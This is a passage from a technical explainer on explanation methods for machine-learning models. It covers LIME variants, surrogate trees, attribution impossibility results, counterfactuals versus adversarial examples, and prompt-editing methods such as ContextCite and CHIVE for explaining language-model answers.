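The researchers tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 each for sentiment, hate speech and grammar, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. People had marked the words that justified each label. The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score about 0.5. The other measure, PR-AUC, depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are ones that people marked. Each cell gives ROC-AUC and then PR-AUC:

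| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

LIME-LLM had the highest ROC-AUC on all three tasks, even though Integrated Gradients can access the classifier's internals. Its lead over Integrated Gradients on sentiment was small. On PR-AUC, Integrated Gradients outperformed LIME-LLM on sentiment and hate speech, and Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that hides words in groups) also outperformed it on sentiment. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the lower PR-AUC scores to their method changing whole phrases, which spreads credit over several words. LLiMe's hate-speech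 scores are hard to interpret because it failed to explain 86% of those texts, probably due to the language model's safety filters.

LIME's scores on hate speech and grammar are strangely low. If broken text had only added noise, they would be near 0.5. A score of 0.255 means LIME usually ranked the marked words below the others, and reversing its rankings would have given 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's score. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the test handled positive and negative weights.

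These scores also measure agreement with people, although the paper describes them as fidelity. A classifier might label a review correctly because of a word that no person would mark, and an explanation that faithfully pointed to that word would lose points. LIME-LLM may have an advantage because it tends to hide words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the words a language model picks as important are likely to resemble a person's choices.

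The results depend somewhat on which language model fills the gaps. The ROC-AUC on sentiment was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the main tests, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. Mihaila and colleagues also report that combining similarity of wording and similarity of meaning is the best way to weight the versions, but their figures support this only for hate speech. Wording alone did better on grammar (0.622 against 0.598), and meaning alone did better on sentiment (0.697 against 0.681). The researchers have not tested the method on long documents or on explaining the output of generative models.

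### When a meaningless change flips the decision

Even a realistic input can produce a useless explanation. The search for the nearest counterfactual can turn up adversarial examples, which are subtly altered inputs that a model mislabels. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an image of a handwritten 0 that a classifier reads as a 5 when a few random dots surround it.

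One explanation for such errors is that many tiny effects can add up. A small image of a digit has 784 pixels, so if a slight change to each pixel moves the classifier's score by 0.001, the changes together can move it by 0.784. Another explanation is that the training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Almost any image is close to others that are unlike anything the classifier has learned from, and the classifier still has to give each of them one of a few labels. A third is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Freiesleben reports that researchers still disagree about the cause.

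An adversarial image is formally a counterfactual, since the change to it alters the model's decision and may also be minimal. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also prove limits on how far apart the results of the two kinds of method can be.

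In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) conclude that the difference is in what the features mean. An applicant can understand "if your income had been 40", but a reader can't learn from a list of 784 slightly different brightness values why the classifier labeled an image as a 0.

Freiesleben thinks the meaningfulness of the changed features cannot fully distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because a change to a meaningful feature can also be adversarial. In his example, a bank's online form asks about pets, and an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more than she has. The statement "If you had had two more pets, the bank would have approved your loan" is easy to understand and true of the model. It does little to explain what makes someone a reliable borrower, but it would help an engineer by revealing a fault in the model.

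In his view, the main difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals is that the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. A perfect digit classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it became a 9, but no adversarial examples. The distinction is clear in principle, but an investigator cannot apply it by querying the model alone, because the model's answers do not show which of them are correct. A person can judge an altered digit by looking at it. In a loan decision, however, the altered applicant does not exist, so the investigator cannot check whether they would have repaid.

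Requiring realistic inputs removes some of these cases but cannot remove all of them. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic and merely absent from the training data.

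## Measuring fidelity and what simplicity costs

After choosing which alternative inputs to use, an investigator can measure an explanation's fidelity on them in several ways. An explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### Agreement, R² and deletion

The simplest measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the simple rule and the lender make the same decision. On the eight mixtures of the refused and comparison applicants, the rule "approve if savings are at least 30" agrees with the lender in seven cases, or 87.5%. The exception is the mixture with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and savings of 5, which the lender approves. The lender's full rule agrees in all eight.

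A high agreement rate means little when one outcome is much more common than the other. If a lender refused 95% of its applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" would agree with it 95% of the time without explaining anything. The measure also ignores how far the surrogate's score is from the model's. If a model approves every applicant with a score above 0.5, a surrogate that gives 0.51 where the model gives 0.99 still counts as agreeing with it.

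R² takes the size of errors into account and gives no credit for always guessing the average. The savings rule makes one error of size 1 on the eight mixtures, so its R² is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.875, or about 0.47, compared with 0.73 for the linear surrogate fitted to the same mixtures. But R² also depends on how much the model's output varies over the chosen neighbourhood. A surrogate with a typical error of 0.1 has an R² of 0.96 if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 0 if the standard deviation is 0.1. An investigator can therefore raise R² by adding distant cases with very different outputs, even if the surrogate is no better near the applicant.

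Deletion tests check an explanation's ranking of features. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) set the highest-ranked features to zero or added random noise to them, then recorded how much the model's output changed. If the ranking is good, the output should change a lot, and it should change only a little when the lowest-ranked features are altered in the same way.

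These tests can miss a feature that has a backup. No single change to the comparison applicant's figures reverses the approval, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Deletion can also create unrealistic inputs. A method called Remove and Retrain deals with this by training the model again without the deleted features, but Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people who need an explanation often have no access to the model. (Another measure, simulatability gain, scores an explanation by how much it improves an observer's predictions.)

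### Accuracy, readability and range

The lender example shows how accuracy, ease of reading and the range of inputs covered trade off against one another:

| Explanation | Conditions | Mixtures covered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if savings are at least 30 | 1 | 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Approve if savings are at least 30, or if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10 | 3 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| For incomes below 40 only, approve if savings are at least 30 | 1, plus a limit | 4 | 4 of 4 |

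The lender's rule is short enough to read in full. An exact description of a neural network could be as hard to read as the network itself, so a short explanation has to be less accurate or, as with local methods such as LIME, cover a narrower range of inputs.

### Trees that imitate the whole model

Global surrogates cover a network's full range of inputs but lose some accuracy. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in 1995. It builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network, using only queries to that network.

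An ordinary tree-learning program divides its training examples at every branch, so it has few left by the time it chooses the lowest questions. TREPAN can make more. At each branch it generates new cases that satisfy all the conditions above that point, asks the network to classify them, and considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a question. It works next on the branch with the highest value of

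reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at that branch, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on them. It therefore adds detail where many cases go wrong. In the experiments it stopped at 15 questions, a limit that Craven and Shavlik set to keep the trees readable.

They compared TREPAN's trees with the networks and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

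| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also fairly small. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. Some of TREPAN's questions take longer to read, however, because they combine conditions, such as requiring at least two of three to hold. The tree for promoters still disagreed with its network on one case in seven, so anyone using it to explain those cases would be giving reasons for a decision the network had not made.

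TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can query the network on unrealistic combinations. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) instead fit a mixture of several clusters to the training data and draw new cases from it. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard tree-building program, in all twelve comparisons, though often by a small margin. They also extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk and compared the corresponding questions in each pair. With 20,000 samples for each choice, an average of 67% were identical, compared with 25% for an older extraction method. Two trees extracted from the same model could therefore still differ in about a third of their questions.

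These programs choose one question at a time and never reconsider it. Newer methods search for the best possible tree of a given size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes two main approaches. One writes the whole tree as equations and inequalities for a general-purpose solver. The other, which includes GOSDT and STreeD, breaks the problem into smaller trees, stores the answers for reuse, and discards any partial tree that cannot be better than the best one found so far. The search becomes much harder as the number of features and possible thresholds grows, so SPLIT optimises only the upper levels and fills in the rest one question at a time.

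Several studies in the survey found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new cases than trees built one question at a time. The methods for building optimal trees learn from labelled data, but an investigator can use them to build a surrogate by supplying the black box's outputs as the labels. The resulting tree is optimal only for the cases the investigator supplied.

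Vidal and Ferry add that single trees, even optimal ones, are rarely competitive on complex tasks. This limits how closely a readable tree can match an accurate network. If a network is right in 95% of cases and no readable tree is right in more than 85%, then every readable tree must disagree with the network in at least 10% of cases, however good the search for a tree is.

### Close to the network, less accurate about the world

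A surrogate may miss the part of a complex model that makes it worth using over a simple one. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs. He then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions, as a surrogate, and another to the actual costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but against the actual costs its R² was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model fitted to those costs.

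The surrogate did not account for 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the network explained only 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the ordinary linear model did. A surrogate with high fidelity can therefore leave out nearly everything the network learned beyond linear relationships.

It is harder to see why the surrogate did so much worse than the ordinary linear model. If both were least-squares fits to the cases used for scoring, a gap of 0.11 would mean a linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's squared error. That would be odd for a well-trained network, so part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the surrogate.

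His other main experiment used California house prices, with models trained on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%. The surrogate predicted actual prices less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the top 10%. The fidelity score did not reflect the network's loss of reliability outside its training range. Fidelity fell to 0.29 in the bottom 10%, so an overall average would have hidden how poorly the surrogate matched the network for that group.

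None of this is a fault if the aim is to describe the network, including its mistakes, but it matters to someone who reads the surrogate as an account of what drives insurance costs or house prices.

### No surrogate fits every neighbourhood

Local surrogates can be more accurate because they approximate the model over a smaller region of inputs, but Han and colleagues prove that this has an unavoidable drawback. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple function to the model over some neighbourhood, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the kind of error they minimise.

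Suppose an investigator has chosen a type of surrogate, such as linear ones. Let

*d* = the smallest value, over all surrogates *g* of that type, of the largest error between *g* and the model on any input.

If the model is itself linear, *d* is zero. Otherwise, however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. Han and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" theorem.

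For linear surrogates and the eight lender mixtures, *d* is 1/3. The surrogate with the smallest worst-case error starts at 0 and adds 1/3 for the comparison applicant's income, 1/3 for the debt and 2/3 for the savings. It is off by 1/3 on five of the mixtures. The surrogate that LIME produced with a narrow kernel fits its four mixtures perfectly. But it has an error of 1 on the mixture with an income of 50, a debt of 5 and savings of 5, where it predicts a refusal and the lender approves.

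Local surrogates can still be useful despite the theorem, because the bad neighbourhood might contain only inputs that nobody cares about. But the theorem means that nobody can identify the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood.

The choice of test can also affect which explanation method looks best. Han and colleagues ran deletion tests on a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and similar methods did best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, gradient-based methods did best. A company could therefore choose a test that favors its preferred method.

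### Attributions that fit opposite models

An attribution can also be exactly right by its own definition and still not answer the question a person has. For example, a lender's score might depend only on income. The applicant earns 32 and scores 0.5. The baseline is two past applicants, one who earned 20 and scored 0.2 and one who earned 50 and scored 0.4, so the average baseline score is 0.3. Because income is the only feature, its attribution must be the whole difference between 0.5 and 0.3, which is +0.2.

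Two different models fit these facts. As income goes from 30 to 34, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.52 in the first model and falls from 0.52 to 0.48 in the second. A small pay rise would therefore help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, but the attribution is +0.2 under both. If the applicant who earned 50 had scored 1.0, the baseline average would be 0.6 and the attribution would be −0.1, even though the scores for incomes near 32 would be unchanged.

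Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen at any input. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline's average output, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

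SHAP has both, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes that some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as the incomes of 20 and 50 do here. Finally, the models under consideration must be flexible enough to show any of the behaviours the user wants to tell apart near the input, while following different straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

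Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides whether a model behaves in one way or another near the input, such as rising or falling. Let the specificity be the guaranteed chance of being right for any model of the first kind, and the sensitivity the guaranteed chance for any model of the second kind. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

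This result covers the worst case, and real networks might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, then tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The tests concerned small changes to the input, which favours methods that only use the network's behaviour near that input. But people tend to ask about such changes. The researchers cite a clinical study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a trial's entry criteria had no effect.

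Attributions can fail even when the model is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features cannot.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other kinds of explanation. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other cases that the original decision alone would have allowed. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, Shapley values are not informative. An anchor with a precision of 95% is not informative either, because a deep enough tree can satisfy it and still make any set of decisions on any finite list of other applicants. A perfect anchor is informative because everyone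 who fits the rule gets the same decision. A counterfactual that is truly the nearest is also informative, because everyone closer gets the original decision. Knowing that the tree is shallow helps, but collecting more explanations does not.

This standard is strict because it requires certainty. A 95% anchor will probably hold for an applicant drawn at random from those who fit the rule, but it doesn't guarantee the outcome for any particular applicant, and somebody challenging a decision would need that guarantee.

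### When methods disagree

In practice, these problems show up as conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

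The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten features, so Krishna and colleagues based their main measures on those:

feature agreement = (number of features in the top *k* of both explanations) ÷ *k*

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that both methods put in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those that both give the same sign. If one method ranks income first, debt second and savings third, and another swaps debt and savings, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

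One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top eleven words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which were applied to single pixels.

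Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a lender's score is 0.01 × income + 0.02 × savings. Savings have the larger weight, so an extra pound of savings raises the score more than an extra pound of income. But for the refused applicant, with an income of 32 and savings of 5, income contributes 0.32 to the score and savings contribute only 0.10. Han and colleagues found that, for a linear model, simple gradients give the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients give the weights multiplied by the inputs. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods agreed strongly within each of these groups and disagreed strongly between them.

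According to *GRANITE* (2026), the other differences come mainly from combinations of features and from correlated features. It divides the inputs into regions where these matter less. For the toy lender, one such region is applicants with savings below 30 and incomes of at least 40. Only debt affects the decision there, so every method should attribute the decision to debt. The user then has to read the regions as part of the explanation.

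Even when one method is used consistently, attributions can differ if the model changes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictive behaviour could receive substantially different attributions. Agreement was strong between models of the same type and much weaker between types, such as trees and linear models. A tree used as a global surrogate can likewise match a network's decisions without having the same attributions, so an investigator should not present the tree's Shapley values as the network's.

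Few practitioners have a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and industry data scientists pairs of such explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Checks an investigator can make

Investigators can avoid some of these mistakes by reporting the neighbourhood, baseline and fidelity measure with the explanation. "The savings rule agrees with the lender on seven of the eight mixtures, and fails when income is high and debt is low" is far more useful than "fidelity is 87.5%". Reporting separate figures for approvals, refusals and unusual groups would expose a rule like "refuse everyone", and a region like the bottom tenth of incomes in Eshbaugh's housing data.

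The cases used to measure fidelity should differ from those used to fit the surrogate. Han and colleagues recommend dividing the altered inputs into separate sets for fitting, tuning and testing, as researchers do when training other models. They know of no LIME software that does this, so a surrogate may fit its own samples well by chance. They also recommend testing the method on a model simple enough for the surrogate to copy exactly, to see whether it recovers that model.

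For a specific question, it is often better to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give a method for finding out whether a feature affects the output at all. The investigator tries random values of the feature near the original and looks for a change. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and the investigator wants to detect an effect of at least 1% when the feature moves by up to 5%. The chance of detecting such an effect with *n* queries is at least

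1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ

Five queries give a 92% chance of detecting an effect, and the method never produces false positives. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features may act in combination. For ten features at once, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

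## Editing prompts to explain a language model's answer

The methods described so far assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but a large language model usually doesn't. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Free text also doesn't come in fixed categories such as "approve" and "refuse", so an investigator has to decide what counts as a different answer before testing whether an edit to the prompt produces one.

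### From one answer to a rate

Suppose the lender replaces its program with a language model that reads each application and writes a letter to the applicant. An investigator defines a behaviour with a yes-or-no question about a single letter, such as "Does this letter refuse the loan?" They run the model 30 times on the same application and count 24 refusals, a rate of 80%. They then delete the sentence about the applicant's debt, run the model another 30 times and count 15 refusals, a rate of 50%. The edit lowered the refusal rate by an estimated 30 percentage points.

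Both rates are estimates, so the difference between them has a margin of error. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* responses, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

The margin here is 23 points, so the true fall could be from 7 to 53 points. With ten responses to each version, the margin would be 40 points, and the investigator could not rule out that the edit had no effect. A margin of 10 points would take about 160 responses to each version. Checking a counterfactual about a language model can therefore take hundreds of queries, while the same claim about the original lender took only one.

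*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses rates of this kind to find which part of a prompt most affects an answer. One prompt asks how many hours two people will take to finish a 360-piece puzzle, given how fast they work, and then tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Despite that instruction, the model gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five responses. When the researchers removed the puzzle's size and the working speeds, only one answer in five changed, although the model no longer had the figures it needed. A low rate of change therefore shows only that the model's answer seldom depended on a part of the prompt, not that the part is irrelevant to the question. Five responses are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one change in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

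### Removing parts of the prompt

If the interface returns probabilities as well as text, the investigator can avoid this sampling noise. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the model can calculate it in one pass. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token in the prompt by how much its presence raises the probability of the response. This score has the same problem with absent features, because it requires the response's probability when one token is unknown, and a language model only gives probabilities for text without gaps.

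*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes whole sentences instead, to find which sentences in a set of documents led a model to make a particular statement. These sentences may not support the statement. For example, a model may misread a sentence and, as a result, write something false that no sentence in the documents supports.

ContextCite repeatedly removes a random selection of sentences and measures the probability of the original statement. It then fits a sparse linear surrogate with Lasso, much as LIME does, but to the log-odds of the statement, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]. Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.98 when sentences A and B are both present, 0.88 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone and 0.12 with neither. Removing B lowers the probability by 0.10 if A is present and by 0.38 if it isn't, so no single weight for B is right in both cases. Removing B lowers the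 log-odds by about 2 in both cases, so a single weight is roughly right.

Usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement, so the surrogate needs few queries. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, using two small open models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, did almost as well on one model but poorly on the other.

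In the most convincing test of ContextCite, researchers hid instructions in the documents, so the correct source was known. When a hidden instruction took over the model's response, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. Its scores are harder to interpret in ordinary use because they reflect the probability of a statement's exact wording. If removing a sentence leads the model to express the same fact in different words, that probability falls even though the content of the answer hasn't changed.

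When the interface returns only text, an investigator can compare the texts. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) removes or changes words in a prompt and measures how much the response changes in meaning. It uses Word Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into those of the other in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate to estimate how much each word in the prompt contributes to the change.

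Over ten prompts, a word that Dehghani had marked as important outranked an unmarked one 84% of the time for both a GPT model and a Llama model, and 88% of the time for Claude. As with LIME-LLM, this measures agreement with a person's judgement. The results for fidelity were less encouraging. On the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the surrogate for the GPT model had an R² of 0.71 with 32 altered prompts but only 0.43 with 256. The prompt's six words allow only 64 combinations of present and absent words, so a set of 256 must repeat some of them. The surrogate makes the same prediction for every repeat, but the model's text may vary, which could explain part of the drop.

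Attributing an answer to single words is much harder in long documents. A 6,000-word contract has 6,000 features, and a thousand random deletions provide almost no information about most of them. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to narrow the search. It runs LIME on the small model to find the most important paragraphs, and then the most important sentences within them. It then runs LIME on the target model, deleting words only from those sentences and leaving the rest of the document unchanged.

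Liu and colleagues tested Focus-LIME on OpenAI's GPT-4o with yes-or-no questions about legal contracts. Removing the 10 words that Focus-LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's original answer by 0.22 on average, and removing the top 100 lowered it by 0.75. Ordinary LIME, with 1,000 queries for each document, scored 0 in both tests. The 10-word result is better evidence that Focus-LIME ranks individual words well. The 100-word result doesn't show this, because deleting that many words from a few sentences can remove the whole relevant clause. When allowed to select twice as many words as legal experts had marked, Focus-LIME found 91% of the marked words.

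Another way to save queries is to make them all in advance. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, collect about 20,000 responses from a model. They train a surrogate to give a low score, called an energy, to matching prompts and responses and a high one to mismatched pairs. They then use the surrogate to train a second small network to pick out the sentences in a prompt that matter most to a chosen sentence in the response. Explaining a new prompt takes no further queries, whereas the version of LIME they compared it with takes 1,000 per prompt, so their method uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

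To test it, they ran the target model once with only the selected sentences and once with everything else, and scored how strongly each new response implied the original sentence. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the scores were 0.62 and 0.51, a gap of 0.11. The gap was 0.13 for LIME and −0.24 for randomly chosen sentences. When Rezaee and colleagues used the probability of the original sentence instead, LIME's lead was much larger, 0.42 against 0.12. Their method uses other prompts to predict which sentences are likely to matter, without testing any of them on the prompt in question, so an investigator who needs to be sure about one answer still has to query the model.

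### Testing causes with CHIVE

Deleting part of a prompt can show that the part matters, but often doesn't show why. To find out, an investigator has to propose a cause and make an edit that isolates it, such as renaming, moving or rewording something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automate this process in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

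CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question to detect the behaviour, and that question stays fixed so that later rates are comparable.
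3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, including rival ones. After each edit, CHIVE collects 30 new responses and another model counts how many show the behaviour. A thorough investigation takes 10 to 15 experiments.
4. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For evaluation data, CHIVE averages five scores and keeps investigations that reach at least 8.

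In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some animation code. The code included a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually put the top of the range at or near 10. CHIVE measured how often the error occurred under various edits:

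| Prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each input does | 73% |
| Model told to look for bugs | 43% |

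The names evidently misled the model, mainly in combination. Either name alone produced few errors, so a surrogate that added their separate effects would have predicted an error rate of about 21% for the original prompt. The investigator's written explanation is less reliable than these measurements. It cites the bug-hunting instruction as evidence against one rival cause, although that instruction halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues accept that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong, and use only the measured rates to score predictions.

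Changing both names reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses (86.7%) to 1 of 30 (3.3%), a drop of 83.3 percentage points. The formula above gives a margin of 14 points, or a range of 70 to 97, but it is unreliable when a count is close to zero. Newcombe's method handles small counts better and gives a range of 62 to 92 points. The investigator tried many edits, and picking the most striking one tends to exaggerate its effect. Even so, luck can't explain a gap this large, which would occur less than once in ten billion attempts if the names made no difference. These ranges cover only random variation between responses, not mistakes by the model that counted the errors.

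### True and false claims, and what they cost

Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds allows for noise. For example, if a rate falls from 75% to 25%, the measured change has a margin of error of 22 points with 30 responses to each version. False claims are not easy to spot because the investigator considered every edit worth testing.

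They then removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that didn't recur when they repeated the edit. For Gemma, this filtering and a step to balance true and false claims reduced the number of claims from 4,433 to 1,294.

Each investigation for this test set cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the target model. About half of that paid for the experiments, and most of the rest paid for the judge's five scores. A lighter version cost about $0.90 per investigation. It produced the training data described below from 28,330 investigations, which cost $26,000 in total. This version measured each rate with only ten responses, which widens the margin in the same example to 38 points, so more of its labels are probably wrong. With a cheaper investigator model, each successful investigation cost less than a tenth as much as with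 Opus.

### Reading activations did not improve predictions

Researchers can also use the claims to test explanations that come from inside a model. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript of a conversation and asked how likely a claim about it was to be true. In some runs, Opus could also consult a tool that reads the target model's activations, its internal numerical states as it processes text. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features.

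The table gives the results for Gemma with three different models making the predictions. The figures are ROC-AUC scores, here the probability that the predictor rates a true claim above a false one:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
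| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers varied how many times the predictor could use a tool. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings, without success.

The tools' output did influence the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus became more accurate on false claims (from 74% to 81%) and less accurate on true ones (from 73% to 63%), because the descriptions tended to lead it to predict that an edit would have no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

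In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor lowered its probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

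Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are easier to detect because they leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. In their test, the cause was already in the prompt, where the predictor could read it.

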